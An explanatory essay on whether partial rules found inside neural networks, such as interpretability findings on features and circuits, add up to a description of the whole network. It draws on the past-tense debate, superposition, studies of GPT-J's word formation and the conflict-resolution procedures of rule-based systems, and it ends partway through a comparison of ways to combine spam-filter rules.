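# Rule-like regularities and rule-based systems: why partial rules for a neural network may not add up to the whole

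## Background: networks, rules and the search for rules inside networks

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training. Its developers write a formula that turns inputs into outputs and contains many adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure then adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the outputs are right often enough. Nobody writes instructions for particular cases. In a rule-based system, by contrast, people write rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", along with a fixed procedure for choosing among the rules and combining them.

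Researchers who look inside trained networks often find rule-like behavior. For example, part of a language model may become active on Arabic script, or a pair of components may continue any repeated phrase the way it continued earlier in the text. Each finding is a partial rule, a statement of the form "on these inputs, the system does this" that is accurate on a limited set of inputs. The set on which researchers claim the rule holds is its domain. Many partial rules may not add up to a description of the whole network, and one reason is the way networks store and combine information.

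### From units to a function

A neural network is made of units, or neurons, each of which holds a single number called its activation. Each connection between units has a positive or negative weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* (the study of the mind by means of such networks) describes one unit's influence on another as the sender's activation times the weight of the connection. The receiving unit adds up these influences and passes the sum through an activation function to get its own activation. With a step function whose threshold is 0.65, a sum of 0.7 gives an activation of 1, and a sum of 0.2 gives 0. Another common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

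Units come in layers. If 100 input units all connect to 100 output units, the network has 10,000 weights. A network with only these two layers cannot compute "exclusive or", the function that returns true when exactly one of p and q is true. Adding hidden layers between input and output removes that limit. In exclusive or, switching p on raises the output when q is off and lowers it when q is on, so the effect of p cannot be described without mentioning q.

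Training sets the weights. The usual procedure, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a function from inputs to outputs. Its total behaviour is the output it gives for every input it could receive, including those nobody has tested.

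Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, explains in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* that people understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron does simple arithmetic. But people do not know why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see.

### Language models

Current large language models are transformers, a type of network that predicts the next piece of a text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a non-technical account of the steps. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a dozen to more than a hundred layers, each with two main parts.

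Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it scores every token up to that point and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. The vector for "bank" therefore differs between a sentence about a river and a sentence about a deposit. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately by expanding it, applying an activation function, and shrinking the result back to the original size.

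Each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add their outputs to the incoming vector rather than overwriting it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write this as h(new) = h(old) + a + f, where a comes from attention and f from the feed-forward part. The vector after the last layer is therefore a sum of contributions. But each layer computes its contribution from the running total below it, so changing an early term also changes the later ones. This makes it harder to explain the parts one at a time.

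The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's illustration, "participants" might get 8% and "women" 6% after "The study found that". The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats.

The total behaviour of a language model is thus a table with one row for every possible sequence of tokens, and each row gives a probability for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 possible inputs of ten tokens. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, takes up to 272,000 tokens of input, according to Barolo. Tests will only ever cover a tiny fraction of the table, so anyone who makes a claim about the untested rows needs a reason to think that those rows follow from what they know.

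### Concepts without a unit of their own

The simplest reason to expect rules inside a network would be that it has one unit for each concept. A designer can build a network that way by hand, with an input unit for "has hooves" and another for "swims". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of coding localist. Trained hidden layers mostly use distributed representation, in which each unit takes part in many concepts and each concept is spread over many units.

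*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer with a single layer. One of its 512 feed-forward neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. No neuron is dedicated to Arabic script. When the researchers listed the 20 texts that activated each neuron most, only one neuron's list included any Arabic, and only in one text. Yet the layer does carry information about Arabic script, in a pattern to which at least 27 neurons contribute noticeably.

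Researchers usually call a pattern like this one a feature. The activations of 512 neurons are 512 numbers, which together define a point in a 512-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers interpret as representing something in the input. The farther the point lies along that direction, the more active the feature is. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the active features for the token "dog" may include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

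The definition of a feature is less settled than the geometric description suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last one but warned against committing to a definition too early.

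The same paper is the standard source on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so an active feature looks a little like its neighbours, an effect called interference. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference causes little error.

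*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features share one number, h. Feature 1 raises h by 1 and feature 2 lowers it by 1. The decoder, the procedure that recovers the features from h, outputs feature 1 when h is positive and feature 2 when h is negative.

| Features present | h | What the decoder returns | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
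| neither | 0 | neither | yes |
| feature 1 only | 1 | feature 1 | yes |
| feature 2 only | −1 | feature 2 | yes |
| both | 0 | neither | no |

Suppose each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Both then occur on one input in 10,000, and the decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature, averaged over all inputs. But the decoder is wrong on every input with both features, and a more complex decoder would not help, because h has the same value as when neither is present.

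The same facts can be written as partial rules. "If feature 1 is present, h is 1" holds on 99% of the inputs in its domain, and so does "if feature 2 is present, h is −1". On an input with both features, the two rules contradict each other and both are false. The correct value is 0, which follows from adding the two contributions, but neither rule states that the contributions add.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large language models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what their toy networks imply for real ones. A neuron that responds to several features is also not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost.

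### Looking for parts: circuits, ablation and sparse autoencoders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks by their internal workings. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal, such as better control. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs means predicting everything the network does, whereas a practical goal may need far less. Researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then check the descriptions.

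Besides features, another sort of part is the circuit, a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out one task. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Rai and colleagues illustrate with a text that mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D". The model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". One attention head records, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". When "D" appears again, a second head uses that record to raise the probability of "urs". Together, the two heads amount to a rule for continuing repeated text. The rule doesn't describe the rest of the network, which may be raising the probability of some other token at the same time.

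To check such a claim, researchers use ablation, which means setting a component's activity to zero or to its average and seeing how the output changes. The component may never be at zero in normal use, so the change could come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of the component. An average has a milder form of the same problem, because it can also be a value the component never takes, just as the average of points evenly spaced around a circle is the centre, which is not on the circle. A third option is to use the component's activity from a different input. For example, the model gets the prompt "The capital city of France is", but one component is given the activity it had when the prompt named Italy. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carried information about the country, at least on prompts of this form.

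Ablation requires a list of parts, and neurons make a poor list when representation is distributed. To find a better one, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the network under study. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion samples from the 512-neuron layer. For each sample, the autoencoder computes 4,096 feature values, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original 512 numbers as a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature value. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt numbers. It also penalises large feature values, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each sample from few features.

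One of the 4,096 features is for Arabic script. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This matters because an autoencoder could in principle pick up a pattern in the text that the network doesn't use. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels. Recovering the feature's value from the activations is near the bottom, showing that an intervention on it changes behaviour is the fifth level, and the top level is an account that correctly predicts changes it wasn't fitted to.

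"This feature is on when the text is in Arabic script" is a good, well-tested partial rule, but it has exceptions in both directions. The feature's weak activations often occur on other text, and it stayed off on five examples of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different feature came on instead. Bricken and colleagues say they picked the features in this part of their study because they were easy to analyse.

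Other researchers write the rules out explicitly. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, searched the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, for patterns like "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English". They also looked for patterns that suppress an output. For example, "Montreal ... speaks" should not lead to "English". Both patterns match a text about Montreal, so something has to determine which one prevails.

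### Two ways to add "-ed"

A list of patterns like these resembles a program, but the resemblance can mislead. "Add -ed" describes most English past tenses: walk, walked; jump, jumped. Imagine two programs that produce past tenses. One contains that rule, along with a list of exceptions such as "went", and it checks the list before it applies the rule. It is a miniature relative of the production systems of classical AI. The other contains no rule at all. It stores a few thousand verbs with their past tenses, and for a new verb it finds the most similar stored verb and copies the change. (Psychologists and linguists have argued since the 1980s over whether people form past tenses by rule or by something closer to this.)

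A tester who tries a thousand regular verbs on both programs will see "-ed" every time and can correctly report that each program adds "-ed". If the tester then types in an invented verb, "spling", the program with the rule prints "splinged". The copying program may print "splang", if it treats "spring" as the nearest verb, or "splung", if it treats "sling" as the nearest. The tester couldn't have predicted which from the report, because the answer depends on a measure of similarity that isn't in it. The tester can add one rule for verbs like "spring" and another for verbs like "sling", each accurate on the verbs that suggested it, but "spling" falls under both, so the two rules together still don't determine its past tense.

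A language model is far larger than either program, and researchers do not know in advance which of the two it resembles on a given task. If they collected thousands of partial rules for one model, each accurate on the inputs where they tested it, would those rules together give the model's total behaviour?

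## Being described by a rule and being produced by one

The two past-tense programs print the same form for every regular verb, but only one contains the rule "add -ed". The behaviour of both is rule-describable, meaning it fits a rule, whatever produces it. Only the program with the rule is rule-guided, because it stores a statement of the rule and uses it to produce its output. When researchers find a regularity in a language model, they have shown that some of its behaviour is rule-describable. They need further evidence to say that it is rule-guided, and people have argued for more than fifty years about what that evidence would be.

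### Regularities and statements of regularities

The philosopher W. V. Quine drew the distinction for grammar in the early 1970s. In his terms, behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule truly describes it, but a rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. Quine pointed out that two different sets of grammatical rules can allow exactly the same English sentences, so what native speakers say fits both sets. We can't tell from a list of acceptable sentences, however long, which set the speakers use, or whether they use either.

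John Searle, another philosopher, added in 1980 that a rule explains what a person does only if the content of the rule plays a causal part in producing the behaviour. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding "Rules"*, accept this requirement but correct the wording. They argue that the content of a rule is just the regularity, which a system can exploit in several ways. A statement of the regularity has to play the causal part, and the system has to hold that statement in a format that counts as a rule. They leave open which formats count.

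The planets are a standard example of behaviour that fits rules without being guided by them. Their orbits fit the laws of physics, but planets don't consult those laws. Taxpayers, by contrast, are guided by rules, since they pay particular amounts because of what the written law says. The same behaviour can also occur with or without guidance by a rule. One driver might stop at a red light because she knows the traffic regulations, while another who has never heard of them stops because he likes the colour. Both fit the rule "if the light is red, stop", and an observer at that junction could not tell them apart. But the second driver might also stop at a green light if he liked its colour.

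The copying program from the previous section is a version of their third example, a "nearest neighbour" strategy based on how verbs sound. This often works as well as a rule, because verbs that sound alike tend to form their past tenses alike. The program relies on this regularity in English, although no rule stating it is written into the program.

Hahn and Chater propose that a system follows a rule if the best available theory of its internal representations and procedures includes a representation of that rule. Any evidence can count towards the best theory. For example, an observer might distinguish a program that works out rules from one that stores examples by the order in which it learns, which verbs are hard for it, or how it handles mistakes in the data. Unlike Quine, Hahn and Chater don't require the system to be able to state its rule, so the test also applies to rules a person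 is unaware of.

People reach for rules quickly because describing a regularity already suggests a theory of what produces it. Someone who notices that English verbs take "-ed" in the past tense can easily suppose that speakers have the rule "for past tense add -ed" in their heads and follow it. The theory may be right, but the regularity alone is no evidence for it over rival theories.

### What counts as using a rule

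Rules and similarity are harder to separate than these examples suggest, because each can be expressed in terms of the other. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) constructs a similarity measure from any rule R by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if R gives the same output for both and to 1 otherwise. A program that copies the output of the nearest stored example will then reproduce R, as long as it has one example for each output. Conversely, "find the most similar stored example and copy its output" is itself a rule.

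They distinguish rules from comparison with stored examples by asking how a system matches a new item with what it has stored. The condition in the rule "if something barks and is furry, it is a dog" is more abstract than any particular animal, since it leaves out size and colour, and an animal either meets it or does not. When a system compares a new item with a stored example, the example is as detailed as the new item, and the match can be better or worse. A system that demands an exact match with a fully detailed example is just a memory bank and cannot generalise. Some cases are still hard to classify. "If it has at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots, it is a builder" reads like a rule, but comparing the item with a typical builder gives the same answers, and so does a network with one layer of weights.

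Production systems, the rule-based programs of classical AI, can carry out any computation that a computer can. Someone could therefore write the copying program as production rules, such as one that compares two verbs and another that remembers the closest so far, and then claim that its past tenses are rule-based after all. Conversely, researchers have built a production system out of a neural network. Hahn and Chater conclude that a claim about rules means little until the person making it specifies a level of description. The copying program consists entirely of rules at the level of single comparison steps, but has no rule at the level of verbs and endings.

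The same applies to neural networks. Every network follows exact rules of arithmetic, but those rules are about units and weights, not verbs. In 1996 the psychologist Jeffrey Elman and his co-authors argued that networks must have rules because they compute functions, and functions are rules. Hahn and Chater replied that by this standard the planets have rules too. They then looked in standard networks for something that could serve as a statement of a rule, and found no good candidate. Hidden units hold intermediate results. The weights make the activation flow correctly, but calling them a statement of the regularity would add no new prediction about the network. In an expert system, by contrast, a user can add a new rule and the system will combine it with the old ones.

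They were writing about the small networks of the 1990s. A user can now type a rule into a language model's prompt, and the model will often apply it, which is closer to the taxpayer's case. Researchers who find a regularity in a model's weights can't rely on this comparison, because nobody put a statement of the regularity there.

### The past-tense dispute

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network to show that a child might learn the English past tense without any explicit rule. *Analyzing a connectionist model as a system of soft rules* (McMillan and Smolensky, 1988) describes how it worked. The input was the sound of a verb stem, coded as a selection from 460 features. Each feature stood for a type of sound together with the types of sound on either side of it, such as a vowel between a back sound and a front sound. The vowel in "came" switched on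 16 features. The output was coded in the same features, which a separate network decoded into a word. A single layer of more than 200,000 weights connected input to output.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added many more verbs, most of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. By the end, it could produce the past tenses of its training verbs and of many others. During training, it went through a phase of adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had earlier got right, as children often do. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a mechanism can produce rule-like behaviour without representing the rule.

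The linguist Alan Prince and the psychologist Steven Pinker published a long reply in 1988. The network failed on many regular verbs it had not met in training, and some of its errors were unlike anything a child says, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". A speaker who has the rule "add -ed" can apply it to any verb, including one that resembles no known verb. Because the network received only the sound of a verb, it could not give "ring" and "wring" their different past tenses. Prince and Pinker also argued that the childlike phase came from the sudden arrival of regular verbs in the eleventh round, a jump that does not occur in children's experience.

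Both sides made concessions. Pinker and Prince accepted that irregular verbs come in families such as "sing" and "ring", and that people extend these families to new words much as an associative memory would. They settled on a mixed theory, in which a rule handles regular verbs and memory the irregular ones. Later network builders dropped the feature coding and the abrupt training schedule and used networks with hidden layers, but they still claimed that one mechanism could handle both kinds of verb. Both sides agreed that most English verbs take "-ed" but disagreed about what causes this pattern.

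### Rewriting the network as eleven rules

McMillan and Smolensky asked whether a set of rules, one for each class of verb, could replace the Rumelhart and McClelland network. They borrowed eleven classes, eight irregular and three regular, from earlier work in linguistics. One class contains verbs that do not change, such as "beat" and "cut". For each class, they trained a fresh copy of the network on only the verbs in that class, and they called the resulting weights a "soft rule".

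To score the output, they started from 1 and subtracted the share of correct features that were missing and the share of incorrect features that were present. The original network scored 0.95 over all the verbs, and the soft rules, each scored on its own class, averaged 0.97. McMillan and Smolensky therefore had eleven accurate partial rules that together covered every verb. They then combined the eleven sets of weights in two ways, by plain addition and by a weighted sum chosen to match the original weights as closely as possible. The scores fell to between 0.54 and 0.62. In that range the right past tense usually still beats its competitors, but often only narrowly.

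The soft rules interfered with each other because none had a condition limiting when it applied. An ordinary rule for unchanging verbs does nothing when the verb is "walk", but the soft version produces some output for every verb, and nobody had trained it on "walk". When McMillan and Smolensky added the weights, each verb got the right contribution from its own rule and ten unplanned contributions from the others.

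They therefore retrained each soft rule to contribute zero for verbs outside its class. In a network with one layer of weights, the total input to each output unit is the sum of the separate rules' contributions. If ten of the contributions are zero, the total equals the contribution of the right rule. Plain addition now scored 0.87, much better but still short of 0.95. Training got the unwanted contributions only near zero, because it generally failed to converge when the target was too strict. The weighted sum did badly again, at 0.52. McMillan and Smolensky's explanation was that many different sets of weights give the same behaviour, so closeness in weights is a poor guide to closeness in output.

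Accuracy within each domain and complete coverage were therefore not enough. The rules came close to adding up only once each also specified what happens outside its domain. The 0.87 also does not show that the original network contained eleven rules, since the soft rules came from new training runs. McMillan and Smolensky present "no rules" and "eleven rules combined by addition" as roughly equivalent ways to view the same knowledge. This is a claim that the network is rule-describable.

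### Rules that apply to anything

The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a stricter test of whether a system has a rule. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he describes rules as operations over variables, like "progressive = stem + -ing". The stem can be any verb, so English speakers can easily form "outgorbacheving". Marcus focuses on functions that apply to every input of a given type and give each one a different output. Nobody can have memorised the output for an input they have never seen, so success on new inputs is good evidence of a rule.

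Marcus's simplest example is copying. Suppose a learner sees four strings of digits, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself. When asked what goes with 1111, people answer 1111. Marcus trained a small network only on strings that ended in 0. The network had one input unit and one output unit per digit, along with some hidden units. Given 1111, it generally returned 1110.

The reason is easiest to see in a network without hidden units, with the learning rule that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for such networks:

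change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activation of the input unit

The last digit is 0 in every training example, so the activation of the last input unit is always 0. The product is then 0, and the weights leading out of that unit never change. The target for the last output unit is also always 0, so training pushes that unit towards 0 whatever the other digits are. Learning to copy the first three digits does not affect the weights into the last output unit. Marcus argues that hidden units do not remove the problem, because the network still has to learn the connections from the hidden units to each output unit separately.

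Training the last unit on both values did not help either. Marcus trained another network to invert all sixteen four-digit strings, turning each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0, and to copy strings when an extra input unit was on. He again left the strings ending in 1 out of the copying examples, and the network still failed to copy 1111.

The training strings are all even when read as binary numbers. "The output equals the input" is an accurate partial rule for this sort of network on even numbers, including ones it has not seen, but it fails on odd numbers. The training data never contradicted the network's answer of 1110, which is a reasonable guess if the last digit has always been 0. A tester who also tried only even numbers would have no reason to suspect that the rule fails on odd ones.

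Marcus rejects both the claim that networks never represent rules and the claim that they always do. A network with one input unit, one output unit and a weight of 1 between them copies any number, and he accepts that it implements the copying rule. The failures he reports depend on networks in which each digit has its own separately trained weights. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so his result does not directly apply to language models. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase, looks more like Marcus's copying rule, but only tests on strange tokens could show whether it works for any token.

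### Exact for units, approximate for concepts

Paul Smolensky made a more general argument in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, an article of 1988. It concerns networks with distributed representations, and its steps are roughly these:

1. A concept such as "coffee" corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and no single unit stands for it.
2. The pattern changes with the context. The activity for coffee in a cup differs from the activity for coffee in a tin.
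3. Equations about units and weights determine exactly what the network does next.
4. A rule about concepts treats all the patterns for "coffee" as the same thing, and so ignores differences that the equations take into account.
5. Rules about concepts are therefore, in general, only approximately true of the network. A complete and precise description has to be about the units.

Smolensky compared the two levels to Newtonian and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are very accurate for large objects, but they are not the exact laws of the particles that make them up.

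His example was a working network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as whether the current goes up or down when a resistance increases. When the question had a consistent answer and the network had unlimited time to settle, its answers obeyed Ohm's law, as if someone had written the law into it. When the question was inconsistent or the time was short, the answers could break the law. The network produced its answers by satisfying as many of its many weak constraints as it could, and Ohm's law described those answers under ideal conditions.

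The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson developed a related position, called "representations without rules", from the late 1980s. They accepted that thinking uses structured representations, something like sentences, but denied that exceptionless rules of the sort a programmer could write down govern how one representation leads to the next. In their view, the true generalisations about thoughts hold only "other things being equal".

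A network could follow exact rules for its units without having exact rules for its representations. Suppose that two slightly different patterns of activity both count as "Tweety is a bird", but the network moves on to "Tweety flies" from only one of them. The arithmetic is exact in both cases, yet a rule that mentions only "Tweety is a bird" can't predict whether "Tweety flies" will follow.

Kenneth Aizawa replied to Horgan and Tienson in 1994 that if the rules for the units are exact, and a fixed scheme assigns patterns to representations, then the two together determine which representations can follow which. The network would then have rules for representations after all. This is correct if any mapping counts as a rule, no matter how long or uninformative. In the Tweety case, though, under the rule obtained this way, "Tweety flies" may or may not follow. Getting a definite prediction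 would mean adding back the details of the activity, and the rule would no longer be about representations alone.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticized networks like Smolensky's on different grounds in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that a network could guarantee this only by implementing a system of symbols and rules. In that case the rules would be as exact as those of an ordinary program, which also runs on hardware that isn't itself symbolic. Marcus's copying network, which has a single weight of 1, shows that such exactness is possible. The rule "the output equals the input" holds for every number and describes the network completely.

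So step 4 is not true of every network. Whether a concept-level description loses something that matters depends on the network's weights, so one has to examine them to find out. In large language models, the distributed representations described in the previous section make steps 1 and 2 plausible, but they do not show how large a concept-level rule's errors would be.

### Does GPT-J form nouns by rule?

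Most tests of grammar in language models use regular patterns, such as subject-verb agreement. On those patterns, a system that follows rules and a system that copies from similar examples give the same answers. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a part of English where the answers differ. Adjectives become nouns with "-ity" or "-ness", as in "sensitivity" and "selfishness". Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity", those in "-ish" take "-ness", and those in "-ive" and "-ous" take either.

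They studied GPT-J, an open model with about six billion weights, because its training text is public. They took all the relevant pairs of adjective and noun from that text and gave them to two much simpler programs. The Minimal Generalization Learner works out rules such as "-ity after -tive", scores each for reliability, and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The Generalized Context Model stores every pair and chooses the noun ending that goes with the stored adjectives most similar to the new one, taking into account how many there are. One version of each program counted every word once, and the other counted every occurrence, so common words counted for more.

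Hofmann and colleagues then invented 200 adjectives, 50 for each ending, and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns appeared in the training text. They recorded which noun GPT-J gave a higher probability, averaged the results over 12 different prompts, and measured how often each program made the same choice.

| Adjective ending | Invented example | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
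|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For the regular endings, the programs always gave the same answers, so the comparison can't show how GPT-J produces them. For the variable endings, the analogy program that counts every occurrence matched GPT-J most closely. For example, the rule program chose "-ity" for the invented word "pepulative", because it has a reliable rule that "-tive" takes "-ity". But in the training text, the similar word "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The analogy program that counts occurrences chose "-ness", and so did GPT-J.

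The margins are modest. For "-ous", the best analogy program beat both rule programs by a statistically significant amount. For "-ive", its lead over the rule program that counts occurrences (68.8% to 66.2%) was not significant. Guessing at random between the two options would match GPT-J about half the time, and even the best program failed to predict roughly three in ten of GPT-J's choices on the variable endings.

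That leaves the mixed theory, with rules for the regular endings and analogy for the rest. In a preprint of the study, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) specified that the rules would add "-ness" after "-ed", "-ing", "-ish" and "-less", and "-ity" after "-able", "-al", "-ar" and "-ic". Linguistic theories with such rules assume that speakers build the regular nouns afresh each time instead of storing them, so a noun's frequency in the training text should make no difference. Hofmann and colleagues took nouns for which only one of the two forms appears in the text, and measured how strongly GPT-J favoured that form. For all ten endings and all 12 prompts, the preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer. They concluded that GPT-J handles none of the ten classes by rule.

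This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The frequency effect shows that GPT-J has stored something about individual nouns, even regular ones. But a transformer's layers add their contributions together, so a network could contain both a general mechanism for "-ness after -ish" and memories of particular nouns, and still show a stronger preference for common nouns. The invented words could have separated these possibilities, but every program made the same predictions for the regular endings. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-J with only one rule learner and one analogy learner, and they did not examine GPT-J's internal activity. They have shown that the rule programs explain the variable endings less well than analogy does, and that a regular ending does not prove that a rule produced it.

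Hofmann and colleagues also had 22 native speakers choose a noun for each invented adjective. The analogy program that counts each word once matched the majority choice best, at 76% for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-J matched it 63% and 50% of the time, and the larger GPT-4 only 44% and 40%. They concluded that people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, while the models' choices depend on how often each word occurs. Janet Pierrehumbert, who co-wrote the study, told Ravindran (2025), in *Q&As with Janet B. Pierrehumbert*, that the models' failure to build a vocabulary like a human one was "very striking".

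A later study of Spanish verbs showed a similar gap. It gave transformers a task from an earlier experiment, in which 107 native speakers saw two forms of an invented verb whose stem changed its last consonant, such as "bus-" and "but-", and had to supply a third. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) found that the models learned an irregular pattern of real Spanish, but none of them extended patterns to new verbs the way people do. Anyone who had inferred from the real verbs that the models and the speakers shared a rule would have made wrong predictions about the invented ones.

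### Cause and coverage

Knowing what produces a regularity helps to predict where it will stop holding. If GPT-J forms nouns by analogy, the noun it chooses for a new adjective should change when a similar word becomes more common in the training text. A rule such as "-ity after -tive" does not predict that change. The same is true of the driver who likes red and the network that copies even numbers.

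Whether rules guide a system is a separate question from how much of its behavior the known rules cover. Newton's laws predict nearly all of the planets' motion, although the planets store no statement of them. Similarly, a set of rules could in principle describe everything a language model does without playing any part in how it works. A system that is guided by rules may also have rules that are still unknown. The past-tense program, for example, contains "add -ed" and a list of exceptions. A researcher who finds the "-ed" line and proves that the program uses it has found a rule that guides the program. But if the researcher has not found the list, or does not know that the program checks it before applying the rule, they will still predict "goed" for "go".

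## Rule-based systems and whether they are the sum of their rules

The past-tense program avoids "goed" only because it checks its exceptions before it applies "add -ed". People who build rule-based systems have to decide such things in advance, by writing a fixed procedure that chooses among the rules and combines them. The system's output therefore depends on that procedure as well as on the separately stated condition-action rules.

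### How a production system runs

The classical kind is the production system. It has a working memory, which is a list of facts about the current case, a set of rules, and an interpreter, which is the program that applies the rules. The interpreter works in a cycle:

1. Matching: it compares every rule's conditions with the facts in working memory and lists the rules whose conditions all hold.
2. Conflict resolution: if several rules are on the list, it picks one by a fixed strategy.
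3. Action: it carries out the action of that rule, which usually adds, changes or deletes facts in working memory.
4. Repeat: it starts again with the changed memory, and stops when no rule matches or when an action tells it to stop.

The past-tense program needs only three rules:

- The "-ed" rule: if there is a verb and no past tense yet, add the verb plus "-ed" as its past tense.
- The "went" rule: if there is a verb, the verb is "go" and there is no past tense yet, add "went" as its past tense.
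- The print rule: if there is a past tense, print it and stop.

The table shows how the program runs on the input "go" under two strategies, one that prefers the rule with the most conditions and one that tries the rules in the order above.

| Step | Most conditions first | Order of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that match in cycle 1 | "-ed" and "went" | "-ed" and "went" |
| Rule chosen | "went" | "-ed" |
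| Past tense now in memory | went | goed |
| Rule that matches in cycle 2 | print | print |
| Output | went | goed |

Both columns use the same rules and input. For "walk", only the "-ed" rule matches in the first cycle, so both versions print "walked".

Real systems use several strategies to choose among matching rules. In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of a program written in the rule language OPS, McDermott explains that if one rule matches all the facts that another matches, and more, OPS picks the more specific one. *Conflict Resolution*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin, gives two principles of a later version, OPS5. A rule can fire (carry out its action) only once on the same facts, which prevents endless loops, and rules that match the newest facts fire first.

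*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) describes a system that lets programmers decide, for each operation, whether to run the most specific of the matching procedures, the one defined last, all of them, or one at random. Running all of them suits a car's warning display, because a message about low tyre pressure doesn't interfere with one about low brake fluid.

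When a system chooses at random, the most anyone can work out in advance is how likely each output is. Ties can cause a similar problem. A rule language from LispWorks compares the matching rules on one criterion after another, but its documentation doesn't specify which rule fires if several remain tied. To predict the output in that case, a user would have to examine the interpreter.

### Four ways to combine the same rules

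Production systems usually apply one rule at a time. Other rule-based programs let several rules contribute to one answer. Consider a spam filter with three rules:

- If the message contains a link, it is spam.
- If the message asks for money, it is spam.
- If the sender is in the address book, it is not spam.

A friend sends a link and asks you to pay your share of last night's dinner. All three rules match, so the result depends on how the filter combines them.

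| Way of combining | What one must know besides the rules | Verdict on the friend's message |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive rules: no two can match the same input | That the conditions never overlap, and what happens when none holds | None, until someone rewrites the conditions |
| Ordered decision list: the first rule that matches decides | The order, and the default when no rule matches | Not spam if the address-book rule comes first, spam if it comes last |
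| Unordered set with voting: every matching rule gets a vote | How much each vote counts, what happens in a tie, and the default | Spam, by two votes to one |
| Weighted addition: the filter adds the weights of the matching rules | The weights, and the total above which a message is spam | With a threshold of 0, not spam if the weights are 1, 1 and −3, but spam if they are 1, 1 and −1 |

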